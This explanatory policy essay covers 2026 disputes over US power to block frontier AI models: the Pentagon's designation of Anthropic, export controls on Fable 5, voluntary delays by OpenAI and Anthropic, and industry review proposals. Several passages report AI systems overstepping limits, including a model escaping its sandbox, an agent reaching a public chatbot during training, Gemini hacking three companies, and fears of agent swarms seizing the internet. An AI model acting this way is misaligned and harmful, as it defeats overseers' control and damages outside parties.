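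The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no reason to expect sabotage from a supplier that had argued openly over a contract. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

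On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation whatever the company's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

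The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because the wording differs, but not about why the government acted. The ultimatum gives the majority's view some support, since it demanded a contract term and didn't ask Anthropic to stop talking. But the Pentagon's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons, and the contract limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Refusing a supplier's terms can explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why it would ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban the government stopped defending in court.

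On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse expects this one to, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The full court had announced no decision by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work, while the California ruling blocks the wider bans.

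### Why a developer with good arguments may still comply

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's label but not over the export controls on Fable 5, even though the controls had obvious legal weaknesses. One reason is that suing could have kept the model blocked for longer. Suppose a company expects talks to restore its model in 18 days, as they did for Fable 5. If it sues and wins, a judge restores the model in 17 days, the time Anthropic's injunction took in California. If it sues and loses, officials have stopped talking and the block lasts a hypothetical 120 days. The company would need a better than 99% chance of winning for the lawsuit to be quicker on average. If it expected talks to take 60 days, a chance of about 58% would be enough.

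Anthropic's experience suggests that officials may keep negotiating with a company that sues them, contrary to what the calculation assumes. On 17 April, while both lawsuits were under way, Amodei and senior White House officials held talks about Mythos that the company called productive. If talks continue, suing costs a company little more than lawyers' fees. But the company can't be sure beforehand that they will continue, and it will need the same officials' cooperation when its next model is ready.

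A developer that wins in court may still lose business. After the two rulings, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. Judge Lin's ruling doesn't oblige any agency to buy Claude, and officials can quietly prefer another supplier. Customers also react without waiting for a court to rule. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm about the Pentagon's measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

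What officials want also matters. Anthropic could satisfy them over Fable 5 with a new classifier and promises of earlier access, while the Pentagon wanted it to give up a principle. After the export order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. That would help it keep serving Americans if it received another such order.

Each settlement leaves the law unclear for the next developer. Legion, a legal-technology company, has sued over the Fable 5 controls, but the government has withdrawn them and can argue that there is nothing left to decide. If the court agrees, the Commerce Department could send the same letter again without a judge having ruled on whether the first was lawful.

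## Voluntary delays and industry's own proposals: how much is due to the threat

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly slowed or stopped work on their newest models without being ordered to. They cited safety each time, but they were also facing lawsuits and federal investigations, so they may have acted partly to avoid a block. Throughout the year, leading figures in the industry also tried to influence which models governments would be able to block.

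### How to tell caution from fear of a block

A delay is a response to a threat to the extent that the company would have delayed less if no public body could have acted against it. Outsiders can't observe what would have happened, but six kinds of evidence help:

- Timing. A company can't react to a threat before it expects one, so a decision that came earlier must have another cause.
- Stated reasons. Companies cite safety whatever their motive. An admission that officials influenced a decision is more informative, and OpenAI made one in June when it limited GPT-5.6. Its silence about officials in later delays is therefore slight evidence that they had asked for nothing.
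- Internal evidence. Emails, test results and minutes from before the announcement would settle most cases, but few outsiders have seen any.
- Cost. A company that gives up a lot of money for a delay that barely lowers the risk of a block probably has another reason. A cheap delay fits either motive.
- Rivals. If every company under the same threat slows down, the threat is a likely cause.
- The end of the delay. A frightened company would normally resume when the threat passed, whereas a company repairing a flaw would resume when it had finished the repair.

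A company's conduct is much stronger evidence of why it delayed a release than its own explanation. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that safety and fear of a block are equally likely motives. If 95% of companies acting for safety would cite safety, and so would 90% of those acting from fear, hearing a company cite it raises the probability of a safety motive only from 50% to 51%. If the observer learns instead that the delay continued after the threat had gone, which would happen in 70% of delays made for safety and 20% of those made from fear, the probability rises from 50% to 78%. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion.

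Accidents complicate all six comparisons because the same accident gives a company a reason to fix its model and officials a reason to threaten the company.

| Delay | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Threats at the time | End of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Development and release of Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability | New federal review framework; reaction to the Hugging Face attack | Release in early September |
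| OpenAI, 25 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Senate and FTC investigations; Florida's lawsuit | No date published |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | The same | No new date published |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Initial training of its next model | Protection against theft; alignment | New Congress; FTC demands; the nonprofits' lawsuit | Planned for January |

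### OpenAI's August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, expanded testing and slowed development until it had the right safeguards.

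OpenAI first published the framework requiring these steps in 2023, long before anyone could have threatened to block Astra. That timing is the best evidence of a safety motive. OpenAI also had some legal reason to comply, because California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The fines would hardly trouble OpenAI, but a public finding that it had ignored its own safety rules would do more damage.

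The timing doesn't show whether the threat of a block caused the delay. Eight weeks earlier the Commerce Department had blocked Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, so OpenAI could expect trouble if it launched a more dangerous model without new safeguards. Officials were briefing selected companies on the new review framework that same week, and Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see their models. A White House official stressed that OpenAI had "voluntarily" told the administration about the delay. That may be accurate, but officials had also described the limits on GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's choice.

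OpenAI had started to slow down before the announcement. At the Black Hat security conference earlier that week, OpenAI employee Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. If OpenAI had been worried only about a block on Astra, it could have held back that model without slowing other work.

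The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra. The company launched the model about four weeks after the August announcement, while the review framework was still secret and the Commerce Department had the same powers as before. The threat therefore remained when the delay ended, which is consistent with OpenAI having finished its safety work or having privately satisfied officials. Safety was probably the main reason for the slowdown, and the threat may explain why OpenAI kept the White House so well informed.

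### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

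The timing of OpenAI's pause doesn't show which threat, if any, prompted it, because the company faced several at once. When it paused on 25 September, Senator Hawley had been investigating it for about two weeks, his subcommittee was about to hold a hearing, and Florida's lawsuit had just returned to state court. Florida had not yet filed its motion, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected one. OpenAI then cited the pause in its defence, which shows that the pause was useful in court but not that OpenAI had planned it for that purpose.

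Altman also had his reputation to consider. Two days before the pause, at the UN Security Council, he had backed strict conditions on training. Continuing to train after an agent had escaped during a training task would have looked bad.

The cost of the pause is also uncertain, since OpenAI has not given a figure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. Training and customers' requests compete for the same kinds of chips. If OpenAI could switch some chips from training to customers' requests, the pause two weeks later would have let it serve more paying users and recover part of the cost. It has not said what it did with the chips.

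OpenAI still risked losing ground to competitors, which it had tried to avoid. Siddiqui relays a Bloomberg report that Altman spoke at a staff meeting about a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Two days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had covered the company's public call for restraint. OpenAI accepted the cost called K in the release calculation by pausing before its rivals had agreed to do the same. Either it saw a serious danger in its models or it thought the risk of a block was high, and both are plausible after that summer's incidents.

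The case of GPT-6.1 Astra has slightly better internal evidence. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had planned an October launch. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout over concerns raised by its own researchers, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The objection was to this particular model's behaviour. It is also clearer what OpenAI gave up than in its other cases, since the launch was only weeks away.

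But the threat of a lawsuit can make an internal warning harder to ignore. If OpenAI had released the model over its researchers' objections and an agent had then broken into another company, the researchers' emails would have been the plaintiffs' best evidence. The researchers' concerns and the company's legal exposure would both have been reasons not to launch, and only the minutes of the meeting could show how much each mattered.

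A comparison with Google doesn't settle the question either. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU, but it still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical blog post. This would be evidence against the threat from Washington as the cause of OpenAI's delays if both companies had faced the same pressure, but Florida, California and the eight other states sued only OpenAI, and the FTC sent its first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had both the worst known accident and the most to fear, so it would have been the likeliest to pause whether it was responding to the accident or to the threat.

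Google disclosed the May hacks only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It is unclear when Google found out, but if it had known for months and announced no pause, that would suggest that companies slow down mainly when outsiders are watching.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns general abilities from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He would extend it if necessary.

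Besides waiting, Anthropic moved over 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. These are the company's own figures, but the outside evaluators it has let in could check them. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to reassign so many employees.

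Amodei had also argued for slowing down before he announced the delay. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, were that companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He could hold these views and still benefit from them, but he had expressed them well before the election and the stock-market listing.

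Delaying pretraining is also a poor way to avoid a block, because it doesn't protect Anthropic's current products. The Commerce Department restricted a model that was already on sale, and the next Claude would have been months from release even without the delay.

Another Anthropic decision, which received less attention, looks more like a response to a threat. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and it limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The government had blocked Fable 5 in June over a weakness in its classifiers, and a second launch with weak classifiers could have brought a second letter. Amodei's explanation, that more capable models need better filters, is just as reasonable, and either motive would have led to the same decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week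 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, which makes the two decisions hard to tell apart.

The delay may be the one that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed in late October. If so, the company chose it before the Democrats won Congress on 3 November, which would be some evidence of a real security concern, though Anthropic might have expected that result. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that regulating AI would be a priority. If the prospectus described an earlier delay, Anthropic has now postponed training twice to protect a model's weights, which would also point to a real security concern.

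Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half its lead. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI. At that speed, the 46 weeks left in a year after the delay would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

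Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Credit-card companies' shares also jumped when they gave way to a threat, but one day's rise is limited evidence of how investors viewed Anthropic's decision. The shares may have been recovering from an earlier fall, since the company's value had dropped from $2 trillion at its debut to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the prospectus had already described the same delay, the announcement gave investors no new information.

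Caution also has commercial value for Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. A delay that attracts engineers and reassures business customers may partly pay for itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

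Amodei described the measures as a demonstration that Anthropic believes in the laws he was proposing. He may therefore have publicised the delay to make regulation more likely rather than to avoid it. Fear of a block probably played a smaller part in this training delay than in any of the OpenAI cases or in Anthropic's pause on general releases.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Nine months earlier, in February, Anthropic had removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. In the new text, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as Axios quoted it.

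The argument has some force. If the most careful of five companies stops, the other four determine how fast the field moves. The argument also fits Anthropic's later requests for laws binding all its competitors, since a compulsory pause would not have this drawback. But any company could use the same reasoning to justify never stopping. Anthropic's six-week delay also weakens the argument, because the company delayed alone and still thought this would reduce risk.

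Anthropic also had more self-interested reasons to drop the pledge. A state law that holds companies to their published commitments can encourage them to make weaker ones, because a company that promises less has less to break. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought this way, and SB 53's fines would be a small reason to rewrite a policy. The commercial reason was bigger, since Anthropic was growing quickly and a binding promise to pause could have cost it billions of dollars.

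The company's conduct since then supports its public explanation to some extent, because it has held back models and training when it no longer had to. But it gave up the fixed rule that let outsiders say in advance when it must stop. Its later delays are therefore harder to interpret than OpenAI's August slowdown, which outsiders could check against such a rule.

### The order that Trump withdrew in May

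The White House planned an Oval Office ceremony on 21 May to sign its order on reviewing frontier models, with the heads of the leading AI companies present. Officials called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had led AI policy at the White House, telephoned the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. One official said Sacks "derailed it".

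Sacks reportedly passed on a fear, common in part of the industry, that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

The best public-interest argument against the draft concerned its practical effects. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and it was doubtful whether the testers could keep up. Neil Chilson, the policy analyst who had criticised informal decisions about Mythos, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that the delay was a real drawback. They also thought officials could favour some companies when choosing the first outside users.

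The fear of licensing was weaker, because the drafters had already included a clause ruling out any compulsory licence or clearance. Those who still objected seem to have opposed any settled government role. Companies and investors also had money at stake. If a review delayed the launch for its full length, cutting it from 90 days to 30 would be worth about $2.6 billion per model, at the $300 million a week in the earlier example.

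Whose interests the calls served is less clear. The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were invited to the ceremony, and the executives in the air evidently intended to go. Planning to attend is weak evidence of support, since few chief executives would turn down the president, but it hardly suggests that they were trying to stop the order. The opposition seems to have come more from investors and their allies. According to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump calls off executive order for AI safety*, technology investors had already objected when Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared new models to drugs that companies must prove safe before sale.

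Trump signed the order 12 days later. He kept the clause against licensing and reduced the government's access to 30 days. The calls may have led to the shorter window, but Trump had also been pressed to be stricter. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to make testing compulsory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that withdrawing the order would leave the government improvising when a dangerous model appeared, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Seventeen days later the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5. The prediction was good, but the withdrawal probably did not cause the problem. If the May draft had given agencies the same 60 days to build the framework, they would have finished by 20 July, too late for Fable 5.

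### Who should have the power to block

On 10 June Anthropic proposed that the US government have the power to block model releases, and two days later the government blocked one of Anthropic's models without having been given that power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model it judged unacceptable after reading the testers' assessment, and the law would guard against political favouritism. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, adds that fines would depend on a company's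 global revenue.

Amodei had previously wanted much less. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised an earlier essay in which he called transparency laws the right place to start on loss of control, although he expected enormously powerful AI within one or two years. In June he explained that the dangers had become clear, above all through Mythos, so lawmakers could now write well-targeted rules. That explanation is reasonable, but a sceptic could answer that Trump had signed his order eight days earlier, so regulation was coming and Anthropic had good reason to propose a version that suited it.

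Parts of the plan suit Anthropic. A company that had already fallen out with the Pentagon would welcome protection against arbitrary decisions, and one that spends heavily on safety testing can meet strict standards more cheaply than its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised a similar objection to Amodei's later proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules only companies with "armies of lawyers" can follow would let the leaders shut out competitors, and that Amodei had no plan for restraining the officials who would hold the power. The second objection is partly unfair to the June plan, which limits that power to four risks.

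Other parts would hurt Anthropic. The government could have used the proposed power against Fable 5, since hacking was one of the four risks, although it would have needed an independent assessment first. Anthropic still asked for such a power in November, after experiencing a block itself. By then Amodei also wanted companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Companies that lobby only to reduce their own burden usually want one national law that overrides state laws.

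He also asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The gap suggests the company will accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals must accept it too.

Supporters of a ban on the most powerful AI systems consider these measures too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If such a ban became likely, a system of tests and waiting periods would be the least burdensome way for the industry to avoid it. That gives Anthropic a reason to propose such a system now, but the bill has little chance while Trump is president.

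Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the industry should pay for its own reviewer, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, his standards body would test models for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities up to 30 days before release. Independent experts would make up most of its board. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to sell a model in the United States.

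The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Such quick agreement among competitors is a reason for suspicion, since they would fund the body that decides how strict their own tests are. Former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler said that limiting the process to companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". He noted that international standards bodies in banking worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

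The case for the plan is that it would bring in skilled testers faster than Congress could and would also cover foreign and open models. Hassabis also told Axios that companies would see being tested as prestigious, which might motivate a developer trying to reach the frontier. But nobody has explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

A standards body would have done little for Fable 5, because the American and British governments had already tested the model for weeks before launch. Anthropic lacked an agreed way to deal with a flaw found after launch. Hassabis's plan would provide one, but the Commerce Department could still ignore it and send a letter. The plan would help companies most if officials treated a pass as a reason to hold back, and the public most if failing had consequences. To his credit, Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory.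 He had hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

OpenAI made its own proposal hours after Amodei's November essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and a series of thresholds that developers could cross only after showing adequate safeguards. They favoured measuring progress by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They would start by asking whether people can still monitor the model.

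OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its perplexity results, and shared standards would protect careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company could stay below a threshold while its model became much more dangerous.

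Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* also points out that the two men did not mention legislation. OpenAI had called for compulsory national rules in September, so the November post looks like a step back, although a short statement of principles may just have left the subject out. With no outside enforcer, the companies would have to police one another. That could be difficult legally, since Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. American drug makers had the same problem in 1993, when they asked for permission to restrain prices together and did not get it.

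### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September gave the companies a way to act together with the president's approval, though the government can't enforce their promises of monitoring and outside assessment.

On a generous interpretation, the accord got commitments from most of the leading American developers in a month when Congress was far from agreeing on a law. Seventeen days before the accord, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. The accord also pushed the other developers towards the same commitment, and Amodei later credited it with advocating similar steps across the industry.

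The timing fits a less generous interpretation equally well, that the companies signed to head off a law. The executives signed the day before the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack and five weeks before an election in which AI was a major issue. An industry-wide promise can weaken the demand for a law, as it did in the experiments on environmental programmes, and Trump, who opposed regulation, could point to the accord as an alternative. But the accord did not end the pressure for a law. Members of the House introduced a bill for compulsory review six weeks later, and within nine weeks the chief executive of one signatory was asking Congress for stricter rules.

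Outsiders can judge whether the accord changed anything inside the companies only if they are allowed to see and publish enough. Anthropic has let in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to CyberScoop. METR published its estimate that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, although this was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. The same kind of access would help to explain the delays, because an evaluator could read the messages that preceded a decision to pause and see whether staff were discussing the model or the Commerce Department.
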